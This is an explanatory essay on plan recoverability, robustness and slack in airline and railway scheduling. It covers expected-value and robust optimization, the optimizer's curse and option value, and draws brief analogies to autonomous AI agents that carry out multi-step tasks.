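# Recoverable plans and optimal plans: what airline scheduling suggests for autonomous AI planners

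## What does it mean for a plan to be recoverable?

A plan is recoverable if the people or machines carrying it out can change it after something goes wrong and still reach an acceptable state, with losses they would have accepted beforehand. The plan that looks best on paper often lacks this property. Airlines are the best-studied case. An airline commits its aircraft, crews and seats months ahead, then has to operate that schedule despite thunderstorms, broken parts and sick pilots. *Review of optimization problems, models and methods for airline disruption management* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces research on repairing disrupted schedules back to 1984. Most of it belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with scheduling and the use of scarce resources. The same problem now arises for AI systems that make and carry out plans by themselves, since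 they too can choose the plan that looks best at the start and find halfway through that they have no good way to change it.

### How an airline builds its schedule

Planning everything at once would take too much computation, so airlines plan in stages, each taking the previous stage's result as given. *Combining Robustness and Recovery for Airline Schedules* (Eggenberg, 2009) describes the usual sequence. About a year before departure, the airline chooses its routes and frequencies and publishes a timetable, which typically repeats every day, every three days or every week. In fleet assignment, it then chooses the type of aircraft for each flight based on expected passenger numbers. One to six months before departure, it plans a route for each individual aircraft. This stage is called tail assignment, after the registration number on the aircraft's tail. The aim is mostly to find any set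 of routes that works, because every aircraft has to reach maintenance before it uses up its permitted days, flying hours or landings. Crew pairing then combines flights into trips that a crew may legally fly, and rostering assigns named people to those trips one or two months before departure. The airline sells tickets throughout this process.

Each stage limits the choices available in the next. Once the fleet planners have put an Airbus A320 on a morning flight, the crew planners can use only pilots with a licence for that type, and most pilots hold a licence for one type or a few very similar ones. Once the crew planners have scheduled a captain to switch aircraft at noon, the second aircraft's departure depends on the first arriving on time. Eggenberg points out that solving the stages one by one gives a worse plan than solving them together. Repairing the plan later is also a problem,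 because a change to an early stage can break the later ones. For instance, a late change of aircraft type nearly always means finding different crew.

### Repairing it on the day

A disruption is an event that makes the current plan infeasible, or much more costly than intended. Staff in an airline's operations control centre watch every flight and change the plan when they must. Even a small airline keeps its centre open all the time. Sunclass Airlines' *Duty Officer til Operations Control Centre*, a Danish job advertisement, describes a team of 18 who cover every hour of the year for an airline with 900 pilots and cabin crew.

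Airline controllers have fairly few options when a schedule is disrupted. *Airline Disruption Management* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2021) lists seven. Controllers can delay a flight, cancel it, swap aircraft or crews between flights, call on reserves, or ask a pilot to fly faster. They can also move resources to where they are needed, by sending crew as passengers ("deadheading") or flying an aircraft empty ("ferrying"), and they can rebook passengers. Deadheading and ferrying are rare because they are so expensive, and cancellation is usually the last resort.

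Su and colleagues give an example of a network with two aircraft and four flights. An aircraft needs 30 minutes between flights and a crew needs 45. A thunderstorm closes one airport from 07:00 to 08:30, so flight 1 leaves late. Its aircraft is scheduled to operate flight 2 next, and its crew is scheduled to work on flight 4. If the controllers only wait, both flights will run at least 15 minutes late. This is propagated delay, which is delay passed on from an earlier flight that used the same aircraft or crew. But the other aircraft is already at the airport where flight 2 begins, so the controllers swap the two aircraft and flight 2 leaves on time, although flight 4 still has to wait for its crew.

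The same reasoning gets much harder with hundreds of flights, and there is little time for it. Davies, Duque and colleagues (2026), who built repair software for the carrier SWISS, point out in *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* that nobody can rebook passengers onto a flight leaving in 30 minutes if the decision takes 45. Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025) observe in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* that controllers under that kind of pressure tend to take the first workable plan they find. The airline usually aims only to have every aircraft where the original schedule needs it by the end of a set recovery period.

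Airlines normally repair the aircraft schedule first, then the crews, then the passengers. Crews and passengers can only travel on flights that have an aircraft, and aircraft are among the most expensive things to have in the wrong place. The order also reflects habit and the fact that most airlines have a separate department for each. Leaving passengers until last is also mathematically convenient because, unlike the crew problem, the passenger problem always has a solution, since the airline can cancel everyone's booking. That would be a terrible solution, and at SWISS passengers account for the largest part of what a repair costs.

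The best evidence on the drawbacks of repairing the aircraft schedule before the crew schedule comes from *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025). The study generated disruptions on real schedules of the Dutch airline KLM. Some disruptions delayed many flights, while others made an aircraft or crew member suddenly unavailable. The baseline was the simplest repair, which passes each delay on to later flights and cancels flights where that fails. The study compared this baseline with a method close to common practice, which finds a near-optimal repair of the aircraft schedule and then fixes the remaining crew problems by passing on delays.

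The near-optimal aircraft repair raised costs from compensation, rebooking and missed connections to 47% above the baseline when flights were late and 89% above it when aircraft or crew were missing. A search that changed aircraft and crews together cut the same costs by 42% and 93%, in under 30 seconds. On the aircraft schedule alone, the near-optimal repair had the lowest total cost of any method. But it rearranged far more than it needed to, changing about four times as many aircraft assignments as a simpler search that fixed only the broken parts, and those changes left more crews out of place.

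These results somewhat overstate the integrated method's advantage, since a real crew desk would do more than pass on delays. When de Bruin and colleagues charged a penalty for every changed assignment, the aircraft-first method beat the baseline after all, by 3% and 50%, compared with 35% and 90% for the integrated search. So much of the damage came from needless changes, and a planner can avoid many of those without solving the whole problem at once. The averages also leave out every disruption that at least one method failed to solve, and the aircraft-first method found a workable plan in only 64% of the late-flight cases and 43% of the others.

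In 2005, Clausen, Larsen and Larsen wrote in *Disruption Management in the Airline Industry* that they knew of no general tool for joint repair that could handle aircraft, crew and passengers in one system. Davies and colleagues have since built one. Shortly before its launch, they compared its plan with that of a controller with more than ten years' experience, for a long-haul aircraft that needed unexpected maintenance. By the tool's own estimate, its plan was over $200,000 cheaper, though this is only one anecdote. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* that step-by-step repair is still common, and warn that it can leave a later step with no feasible answer.

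### Robust, recoverable, reversible

Everyday speech runs several ideas together here, and the argument about AI planners depends on keeping them apart.

The nominal cost of a plan is what it costs if everything goes as planned. For an airline, that is the fuel, wages and landing fees of a day on which every flight leaves on time. Slack is time or resources that the plan does not need if all goes well, such as 20 extra minutes on the ground between two flights. Slack adds to the nominal cost, or at least uses up something the airline could have sold, so a planner who minimises nominal cost will remove it. Davies and colleagues describe how this happens in tail assignment, which is the choice of aircraft for each flight. A new aircraft can burn up to 10% less fuel than an old one of the same type, so unless the software penalises short turnarounds, the best solution will "pack the most efficient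 aircraft's schedule as full as possible". Kohl, Larsen and colleagues, in *Airline Disruption Management*, had already described airlines' optimised schedules as having very little slack left.

Robustness is a plan's ability to absorb disturbances without being changed. If an aircraft with 20 minutes to spare lands 15 minutes late, the next flight still leaves on time, and nobody in the control centre has to do anything. Recoverability is the ability to reach an acceptable state at bounded cost by changing the plan after a disruption. In the four-flight network, the schedule could not absorb the storm, but a second aircraft happened to be in the right place, so a cheap aircraft swap rescued one of the flights.

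Slack in a schedule can serve two purposes, though not always both at once. At SWISS, a few spare minutes between flights absorb small delays, while a gap of several hours lets an aircraft stand in for one that has broken down. Davies and colleagues found that a gap of one or two hours is longer than small delays require and too short for a stand-in.

The definition needs the words "at bounded cost" because without them every airline schedule would count as recoverable. The SWISS software, for example, treats every future flight as one that controllers may cancel, so it always has at least one feasible plan, which is to cancel every flight that has not yet left. A useful definition therefore includes a recovery budget, the largest recovery cost that the airline accepts in advance. Recovery cost covers delays, cancellations and the extra work of the repair. Formal models of recovery include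 this limit in the planning problem itself.

Reversibility is the ability to return to the state before an action. A controller who assigns a different aircraft to the evening flight can switch back to the original until passengers start boarding.

Undoing an action is often the easiest way to recover from it, but reversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to be recoverable. An airline cannot bring back a cancelled flight once the departure time has passed and the passengers have gone off to hotels and other airlines, but it can rebook the passengers, move the aircraft and run its normal timetable the next morning. Conversely, suppose a piece of software deletes a file of customer orders and restores it from a backup an hour later. The file is exactly as it was, but the orders that the warehouse failed to ship in that hour are still late, and a customer who gave up and bought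 elsewhere is still gone.

### How far the comparison with AI planners goes

An autonomous AI planner chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out. Typically it is a software agent, a language model with access to tools such as a file system, a web browser or a company's email. Given a request like "move our customer database to the new server", it works through the steps without asking for approval at each one.

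The agent's problem is structured like an airline's. Its early steps limit what it can do later. Once it has pointed the company's website at the new server, new orders arrive there, the old database goes out of date, and switching back means losing or merging data. Something can fail when half the work is done and customers are waiting. The fastest plan also has no slack, because a backup and a trial run take time and add nothing if all goes well. The KLM experiment is not evidence about software agents, but it suggests that an agent that finds the best fix for the step that broke, and ignores whatever depends on that step, may do more harm than one that changes as little as it can.

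Three things set airlines apart, and all of them make recovery easier for the airline.

Airlines solve nearly the same problem every day. SWISS controllers used the scheduling part of their software on 1,038 days between January 2022 and January 2025. With that much repetition, an airline can find out whether ten extra minutes at Zurich are worthwhile on average, and change the number next season if they aren't. It can also tidy up the day's hasty repairs each night, when most aircraft are parked or on fairly predictable long-haul flights. A company may move its customer database once in ten years, so it has no average to learn from, and the task has no built-in pause for tidying up earlier fixes.

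Airlines also know what disruptions to expect. About 21% of flights in the United States arrived more than 15 minutes late in 2019, according to official figures cited by Su and colleagues. An airline cannot predict which of tomorrow's flights will be late, but it knows roughly how many will be and why. An agent on an unfamiliar task has no such record. Some of its disruptions will also be its own mistakes, which can be harder to notice than a missing aircraft. If it has misread the request, every step may run without an error message while the plan moves further from what the user wanted.

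Finally, airlines employ people whose job is recovery. The Scandinavian carrier SAS lists "Passenger Recovery" as a line of work alongside flight dispatch and crew planning. Software has not replaced these people. At SWISS, controllers worked out by hand 74% of the changes they made since January 2022. *AC 120-101* (2010), from the US aviation regulator FAA, also requires any airline that puts operational control and business management in one centre to make sure that marketing or financial motives do not adversely influence operations. Having such staff does not guarantee recovery, as the collapses at Southwest Airlines and the Indian carrier IndiGo showed, but a software agent often has no counterpart to them. The system that made the plan must also detect when the plan has failed, assess the damage and choose the repair, and the person who asked for the work may not look at it until the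 next morning.

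## When does maximising expected value produce a fragile plan?

A planner that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the plan with the highest total. If all the plans do the same job and differ only in cost, it picks the one with the lowest average cost. This rule doesn't inherently favour fragile plans, which are cheap on a good day and very expensive to repair on a bad one. It produces a fragile plan when the planner leaves out the cost of repairs or estimates it badly, and both mistakes are easy to make.

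In an invented example, an airline can operate the same day's flights in three ways, and the only possible disruption is a long morning delay. Plan A packs the flights tightly. It costs $100,000, but a delay spreads through the rest of the day and adds $150,000. Plan B costs $106,000 and brings two aircraft to the same airport at midday. Controllers can then swap them, so a delay adds only $40,000. Plan C costs $130,000 and leaves gaps long enough to absorb the delay, so the schedule never needs repair.

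### Four objectives

The best plan depends on what the planner minimises. Plan x has nominal cost c(x), and each scenario s in the set of scenarios S has probability p(s). F(s) is the set of plans that work in scenario s, and r(x, y) is the recovery cost of changing plan x into plan y.

| Objective | Formula | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | minimise c(x) | A |
| Nominal plus expected recovery cost | minimise c(x) + Σ p(s) · r(x, y(s)), with y(s) in F(s) for every s | B, at a 10% chance of delay |
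| Strict robustness | minimise c(x), with x in F(s) for every s in S | C |
| Recoverable robustness | minimise c(x), with R(x, s) in F(s) and r(x, R(x, s)) ≤ λ for every s in S | B, at a recovery budget λ of 50 |

A planner that minimises nominal cost ignores the delay and picks A.

Two-stage stochastic programming adds the average cost of repairs to the cost of the plan. The planner fixes x in advance and chooses the repaired plan y(s) once scenario s is known. At a 10% chance of delay, A costs 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 115 on average, B costs 110 and C costs 130. The method needs a probability and a separate set of repair decisions for every scenario, so the calculation grows fast. Twenty flights that can each be late or on time make about a million scenarios. Lusby, Larsen and Bull (2018) note in *A Survey on Robustness in Railway Planning* that planners may therefore work with a sample of the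 scenarios.

Strict robustness does without probabilities. The plan has to work unchanged in every scenario in the set, and only C does.

Recoverable robustness allows repairs but limits them. *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications* (Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues, 2009) develops it for train timetables. The planner chooses a plan x together with a repair procedure R, which must turn x into a workable plan in every likely scenario without exceeding the recovery budget λ. A budget of 50 rules out plan A, whose repair costs 150. B is the cheaper of the two remaining plans.

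Without the definition's limits on R, the railway could solve the entire planning problem again once it knew what had gone wrong, and there would be little point in preparing. Liebchen and colleagues therefore restrict what the procedure may change or how much computing it may do. If the only permitted procedure is to leave the plan alone, recoverable robustness becomes strict robustness.

They also give a good reason to choose the plan and the procedure together. Suppose local trains wait up to seven minutes for each other, while an express waits at most two minutes for a local. One late local train can then delay a second, whose passengers miss the express. The railway could make the express wait longer, or it could keep the waiting rule and schedule a few more minutes for that connection. If one office writes the timetable and another sets the waiting rules, neither can easily tell which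 change is better.

The planner can also choose the budget in the same calculation, by minimising c(x) + g(λ), where g(λ) is a charge for the budget. With a charge of 0.1 per unit, the totals in the example are again 115, 110 and 130. They match the two-stage totals only because the example has a single disruption. With several disruptions, two-stage programming averages over all the repairs, while recoverable robustness counts only the most expensive one.

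### What a correct calculation already buys

The expected-value planner picked B over A without being told to favour recoverable plans. B's recoverability premium, the extra nominal cost, is 6, and B saves 110 whenever a delay occurs. The premium is worth paying if it is less than the probability of a delay times the saving, which here is 0.10 × 110 = 11. A and B break even when the probability of a delay is 6 ÷ 110, or about 5.5%. C fails the same test against B because it costs 24 more and saves 40 on one day in ten, an expected saving of 4. C becomes the cheapest plan only if delays occur on more than 60% of days.

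So an expected-value planner that models recovery correctly already chooses the right amount of recoverability, which is sometimes none. If the chance of a delay is 3%, A costs 104.5 on average and B costs 107.2, so A is the better choice even though it will occasionally cost 250. Telling such a planner to prefer recoverable plans as well would make it count the benefit of recoverability twice. A fixed recovery budget of 50 has this effect, because it forces the airline to choose B, which costs an extra 2.7 a day on average.

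This conclusion assumes that average cost is what matters, which is mostly true for an airline that operates the schedule every day. But for a small firm that takes the gamble once and would go bankrupt at a cost of 250, the harm is much greater than 250. The planner can account for this within expected-value theory by including the bankruptcy in the recovery cost. If A's repair counts as 400 instead of 150, B has the lower expected cost even at 3%. A recovery budget is a cruder way to get the same result, but it is easier to state and check.

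### How the calculation goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave out recovery costs. The planner then picks A and pays 5 a day more on average than it would with B. People may take a long time to notice, because A is cheaper by 6 on nine days out of ten and costs 104 more on the tenth. Anyone who compares the plans over a run of ordinary days will prefer A.

Leaving out part of the cost can have the same effect. If the planner counts crew overtime but omits hotels and compensation for passengers, it might estimate A's repair cost at 50. A's total is then 105, so A beats B again.

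A model that lets the planner see the whole scenario before choosing a repair can underestimate the total cost, even if it includes every type of cost. Liebchen and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness of their own basic timetable model. Real controllers have to act while the disruption is still unfolding, and may swap two aircraft an hour before learning that the second one also has a fault. A model in which events and decisions alternate would be more realistic, but even quite restricted versions are so hard that a computer probably cannot quickly check whether a proposed answer is any good.

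Errors in the estimated probability of a disruption do the most harm when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Suppose the true chance of a delay is 10% and the planner believes it is 5%. A then seems to cost 107.5 and B 108, so the planner picks A and loses 5 a day. If the planner believes 10% and the truth is 5%, it picks B and loses only 0.5 a day. Wrongly choosing B can never lose more than the premium of 6, but the loss from wrongly choosing A grows with the true probability and reaches 27 a day at 30%.

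A short record makes it easy to underestimate the probability of a delay. If delays occur on one day in ten, an airline still has a 12% chance of seeing none in its first 20 days. A planner can also underestimate the probability by using the most likely value instead of the average. Suppose a planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the probability is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The average is 7.6%, which is above the break-even point, so B is the right choice, but a planner who enters 2% into the formula will choose A.

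Planners can also go wrong by treating disruptions as independent when the repairs rely on the same resource. Correlation alone does not change an average. If ten aircraft each have a 10% chance of a delay that costs 40 to repair, the expected bill is 40 whether the delays come one at a time or all together. But Plan B is cheap to repair only because a second aircraft is free for the swap. If both aircraft are delayed, suppose the repair costs 150, as under A. With independent delays, this happens in one delay out of ten, and B's average cost rises only from 110 to 111.1. If every delay comes from a snowstorm that stops both aircraft, B's average cost is 121, and the airline would have been better off with A. Once more than about 45% of delays hit both aircraft, B is no longer worth its premium, and a planner that assumes independence will pay extra for a swap that is often unavailable.

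A planner can't assign a probability to an event that nobody thought of. Recoverable robustness guarantees a repair only in the likely scenarios, and Liebchen and colleagues say that a published timetable should not prepare for catastrophes. Plan C is limited in the same way. It never needs repair after the kind of delay it allows for, but its long gaps are useless if the airport closes for two days. A general repair rule can work better. Liebchen and colleagues show that a simple rule for how long each type of train waits for another produces a workable timetable in any scenario, including those outside the likely set, although the delays may then exceed the budget. So a planner who expects surprises has some reason to prefer a flexible way of changing the plan over a fixed amount of slack.

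The last of these errors arises even if every estimate is correct on average. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimiser's curse. When a planner compares many plans and takes the one with the highest estimate, that plan is probably good, but its estimate is probably also too high, so the result tends to fall short of it. If three options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about two standard deviations.

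The optimizer's curse weakens as the options differ more in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. With gaps of one standard deviation between the options, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the planner finds the truly best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the planner finds the best option 98% of the time.

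The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic, but the decision may still be a good one. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan that looks best is still the best bet. The curse biases the choice towards fragile plans when their costs are harder to estimate than those of other plans. This is plausibly true of tight schedules, because so much of their cost depends on rare events.

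Suppose the airline considers ten tight plans like A, each with a true average cost of 115, and estimates each cost with a standard error of 10. It knows that B costs 110. In more than 97% of cases, at least one tight plan will look cheaper than B. The cheapest-looking plan will have an estimate of about 100 on average, but the airline will pay an average of 115 if it chooses that plan. Searching a thousand tight plans makes this underestimate larger, so a faster planner gives no protection.

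The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. If m is that average, τ² the variance of the true costs within the group and σ² the variance of the estimation error, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The ten tight plans all have the same true cost, so τ² is zero, every corrected estimate is 115 and the airline picks B. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a refined version of this correction at Meta. It reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were substantially wrong. But the planner still needs to know roughly how noisy its estimates are, which is hard to work out for a job it has never done.

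### What waiting is worth

So far the airline has had to choose immediately. If it can wait until it knows more, making an irreversible choice now has a further disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to choose better later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

Suppose a perfectly reliable forecast arrives the evening before, while all three plans are still open. If it predicts no delay, the airline flies A for 100. If it predicts a delay, the airline flies C for 130, since B would cost 146 and A 250. The average cost is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 130 = 103, compared with 110 for committing to B today. Keeping the plans open until the evening is therefore worth up to 7. With the forecast, the airline would never fly B, because B is worth its extra cost only when the airline doesn't know whether there will be a delay.

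*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example in which waiting is better than making an investment that looks profitable today. A firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300. The standard rule is to invest whenever the expected profit is positive. But if the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has gone up. Its expected profit is then $386 in today's money, which is $86 more than if it builds now, even though it loses a year of sales.

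That $86 is the gain from seeing the price before deciding, minus the loss from delay. A firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would expect a profit of about $273, so the delay alone costs about $27. Seeing the price first adds about $114. Economists have used "option value" for both the gain from learning and the net gain from waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how the two are related and that a planner who confuses them can apply the wrong decision rule.

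The idea goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, considered choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it will be worth if left alone. According to Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, both papers showed that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation and lean towards developing at once. This bias does not depend on risk aversion. An expected-value planner can have every cost and probability right and still favour irreversible steps because it assumes it will never know more than it does today.

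Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, tie the value of flexibility to the amount of information the decision-maker expects to receive. An airline gains nothing by waiting for a forecast that never comes or that could not change its choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that for all-or-nothing choices, the Arrow–Fisher–Henry option value cannot exceed the value of the information.

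Economists have argued about how widely the result holds. The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that increase linearly. Several later papers concluded that when the choice is one of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear, better prospects of learning need not make people more cautious. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the result holds widely and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending a result he had helped to discover, but the paper shows that some conditions critics had called necessary are not.

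The evidence on how large option value is in practice is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary value of the forest right. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. They estimated that committing now, instead of a year later with better knowledge, had a cost equal to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

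Waiting can also be the wrong choice. If Pindyck's factory costs less than $642, the firm should build it immediately, because the sales lost by waiting outweigh the risk of a fall in price. Building immediately may also be better if a competitor is about to enter the market or a patent is about to expire. Sometimes waiting is itself irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann discuss a polluted lake that may never recover if the authorities delay. Controlling the pollution now keeps options open, because the authorities can relax the controls later if they prove unnecessary.

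### Paying too much for safety

A planner can also spend more on protection than it is worth. At a 10% chance of delay, C costs 20 more than B on average. The strict robustness criterion still selects C because it does not depend on how likely a delay is or how much it would cost the airline to repair B.

Bertsimas and Sim introduced the phrase "price of robustness" in 2004. Lusby and colleagues explain that it refers to the trade-off between a plan's chance of failing and its extra cost compared with the plan that ignores uncertainty. For C, the extra cost is 30, but it is harder to measure on a real schedule.

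Bertsimas and Sim's method lowers this price by assuming that only a limited number of things go wrong at once. Take a mechanic with ten jobs in a shift, each of which lasts 60 minutes or, if it overruns, 75. A strictly robust shift allows for ten overruns and lasts 750 minutes. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner pick a number, Γ, and protect against the worst combination of Γ overruns. The constraint becomes

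normal durations + the Γ largest possible overruns ≤ length of the shift.

With Γ = 2 the shift lasts 630 minutes, 5% more than the nominal 600 instead of 25% more. If each job overruns one time in ten, independently of the others, the work will exceed the shift only 7% of the time. If the overruns have a common cause, such as a missing tool, 7% may be far too low.

The method works here because ten uncertain jobs share a single limit. It does not help with a train timetable, where each leg of each journey has its own limit. Liebchen and colleagues consider a very mild case where at most one leg in the network runs late, by Δ minutes. Nobody knows in advance which leg will be late, and a strictly robust timetable cannot be changed, so every leg needs Δ extra minutes. This requirement disappears if the railway can adjust the timetable during the day, even if it can only let later trains run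 late.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling*, Goerigk and Schöbel (2010) measured this trade-off on a network the size of Germany's intercity system over an eight-hour service day. In one set of tests, every leg could take up to 30% longer, as in bad weather. In the other, only one leg ran late, but it could take up to twice as long. They compared several kinds of timetable, including a strictly robust one, a recoverable one and one that simply added 6% to every leg. They also tested "light robustness", which comes as close to strict robustness as possible without increasing total travel time by more than a set limit, here 10%.

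The strict timetable increased passengers' planned travel time the most. Goerigk and Schöbel thought the increase might still be acceptable in the bad-weather tests, but it was far too much in the single-delay tests. The strict timetable has to allow double time for every leg to stay safe against any one leg taking twice as long. The recoverable timetable added a moderate amount of travel time in both sets of tests.

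In the bad-weather tests, the recoverable timetable had more slack on average than the strict one, but put more of it on legs that few passengers use. It also often failed to work without changes. In the single-delay tests, the flat 6% and light-robust timetables worked unchanged more often, and did so moderately often even when the delay was long. This is expected, since the recoverable timetable saves travel time by relying on repairs. It is probably a poor choice for a railway that is bad at them.

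Goerigk and Schöbel conclude that the best approach depends on the kind of disruption. They tested one network, which is not enough to establish a general ranking, especially since they set the budgets themselves and never delayed more than one leg at a time in the second set of tests. The finding about strict robustness is better supported, because it follows from the formula as well as from the numerical results.

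Planners can sometimes make a plan recoverable while giving up almost nothing. Liebchen and colleagues report a test at Palermo's central station, where planners assign trains to platforms and to the tracks leading in and out. In all seven periods of the day, the recoverable plan handled as many trains as the ordinary plan, and it cut the maximum propagated delay by 14% to 35%. It did take longer to calculate. For the period from 07:30 to 09:00, it took just over an hour, compared with seven seconds for the ordinary plan. The ordinary method already used a rule of thumb that discouraged tight spacing between conflicting trains, so the improvement came from modelling how delays spread. Airline researchers have applied the same idea to aircraft routes.

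## How much does spare time in a schedule buy?

Spare time between flights keeps one late flight from delaying the next. Half an hour can prevent a lot of delay or none, depending on where it is in the schedule.

### How a delay spreads

A flight's arrival delay has two parts. One is its own new delay, from a thunderstorm, say, or a broken part. The other is whatever part of the previous flight's delay exceeds the slack between the two flights:

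arrival delay = new delay + max(previous flight's arrival delay − slack, 0).

Slack here means an aircraft's scheduled time on the ground minus its turn time, which is how long it takes to unload, clean, refuel and board it. Suppose an aircraft is scheduled to land at 10:00 and leave at 11:00, and its turn time is 40 minutes. It has 20 minutes of slack, so if it lands 50 minutes late, its next flight leaves at least 30 minutes late.

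In an invented example, one aircraft makes four flights in a day, and the planner has 30 minutes of slack to divide among the three gaps between them. On a day with early trouble, the four flights have new delays of 40, 0, 10 and 0 minutes. On a day with late trouble, the only new delay is 40 minutes on the third flight.

| Where the slack goes | Arrival delays, early trouble | Total | Arrival delays, late trouble | Total |
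|---|---|---|---|---|
| All after the first flight | 40, 10, 20, 20 | 90 | 0, 0, 40, 40 | 80 |
| 10 minutes in each gap | 40, 30, 30, 20 | 120 | 0, 0, 40, 30 | 70 |
| All before the last flight | 40, 40, 50, 20 | 150 | 0, 0, 40, 10 | 50 |

When a delay starts early in the day, each minute of slack after the first flight saves three minutes of total delay, because the three remaining flights would each run a minute later without it. A minute of slack before the last flight saves only one. When a delay starts late in the day, slack before the last flight saves more than slack after the first, because the aircraft has already used up the early slack by standing idle and can't keep it for the afternoon.

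In this example, a planner who doesn't know which kind of day is coming never gets the lowest average delay by spreading the slack evenly. The best plan puts all the slack after the first flight if more than a third of days have early trouble, and all of it before the last flight if fewer do. At exactly one third, both of those plans average 83 minutes of delay and the even spread averages 87. So the planner needs to know where delays usually start, which matters as much as having more slack.

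A real delay also branches, because an aircraft and its pilots often go on to different flights. AhmadBeygi, Cohn and Lapp (2008), in *Decreasing Airline Delay Propagation by Re-Allocating Scheduled Slack*, trace a flight that leaves 180 minutes late. Its aircraft and pilots then go to separate flights, which have 10 and 15 minutes of slack and so leave 170 and 165 minutes late. The first of these has two hours of slack before the next flight, which still leaves 50 minutes late, and the flight after that leaves 45 minutes late. In total, the original 180-minute delay causes another 430 minutes of delay across four other flights.

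Late-arriving aircraft accounted for about a third of the delay at major US airports in November 2007, according to official figures cited by AhmadBeygi and colleagues. In Europe, delay inherited from earlier flights has made up about 45% of departure delay for many years, according to *Stochastic Delay Cost Functions to Estimate Delay Propagation under Uncertainty*. These shares limit how much delay slack between flights can remove, because slack can stop a delay from spreading to later flights but can't prevent the original delay.

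### The Air France study

*Managing delay in tail assignment* (Baty and Parmentier, 2026) estimates how much Air France could gain from better-placed slack. It uses 129 real planning problems from late 2022, each with 60 to 600 flights and 4 to 20 aircraft of one type over 4 to 10 days. The timetable and maintenance visits are fixed, so the planner decides only which aircraft flies which sequence of flights.

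As at SWISS, minimising fuel alone would fill the most efficient aircraft's schedule and leave only short gaps. Baty and Parmentier's method instead minimises the sum of operating cost and the average cost of delay. It averages over up to 100 scenarios, each of which gives every flight a new delay and then applies the propagation rule. Long delays cost more per minute than short ones because they lead to missed connections, compensation and crew overtime.

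Compared with plans that ignore delay, the new plans raised operating cost by about 21% and cut delay cost by about 79%. Total cost fell by about 62%.

Air France would presumably save much less than 62% by adopting the method, because it doesn't fly plans like the baseline plans in the comparison. Airlines normally require some minimum slack between flights. Baty and Parmentier left that requirement out of their baseline, which they say gives it unrealistically low operating costs and potentially very high delay costs. The percentages are consistent only if delays cost several times as much as operations in the baseline, which suggests how extreme those plans are. A fair test would compare the new plans with the ones Air France's planners produce, including their manual corrections.

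The 21% is also an average of very different figures. Operating cost rose by about 6% in the smallest problems and 8% in the largest, but by 37% in those with 201 to 400 flights. It isn't clear why the increase was so much larger for medium-sized problems.

The number of scenarios used to build a plan made little difference. When Baty and Parmentier tested the plans on 100 scenarios, those built with one scenario cut the total cost by 60%, and those built with five or more cut it by 62%. The method therefore probably didn't do well only because its plans were built using the test scenarios. A planner with a short record to learn from may also do well, though even one scenario contains a delay figure for every flight in the week.

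The model also assumes that routes cannot change once they are set. In practice, controllers would swap aircraft and cancel flights on a bad day, which would prevent some of the baseline's delay. The study therefore measures robustness but not recoverability, and it probably overstates the benefit of slack for an airline that is good at repairing its schedule.

### Why a minimum buffer everywhere often fails

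The usual way to protect a schedule is to raise the required turn time, so that every connection the software may use has some slack. This is quick to calculate, but Baty and Parmentier report that it often leaves no workable plan.

Suppose an aircraft lands at a small airport at 10:00 and needs 40 minutes on the ground, and the only flight out leaves at 10:50. The connection has 10 minutes of slack. If the airline requires 15, the software can't assign the aircraft to that flight, which leaves the flight uncovered and the aircraft stranded. One such connection makes the whole week's scheduling problem infeasible, even if every other aircraft has an hour to spare.

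Planners then have to find the offending connections and relax the rule by hand. Adding a penalty for expected delay avoids this, because the software can still use a tight connection if it accepts the penalty. It can also offset the risk elsewhere, for example by assigning an incoming aircraft that is rarely late. This method takes more computing time. Baty and Parmentier's software solved a problem in five seconds on average when it ignored delay, but needed more than nine hours for the hardest one when it used 100 scenarios to account for delay. That is acceptable for an airline planning a week ahead.

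### Moving the slack that is already there

The Air France plans use extra fuel to create slack. Other researchers have tried to get the same protection at almost no extra cost by moving the spare minutes already in a schedule.

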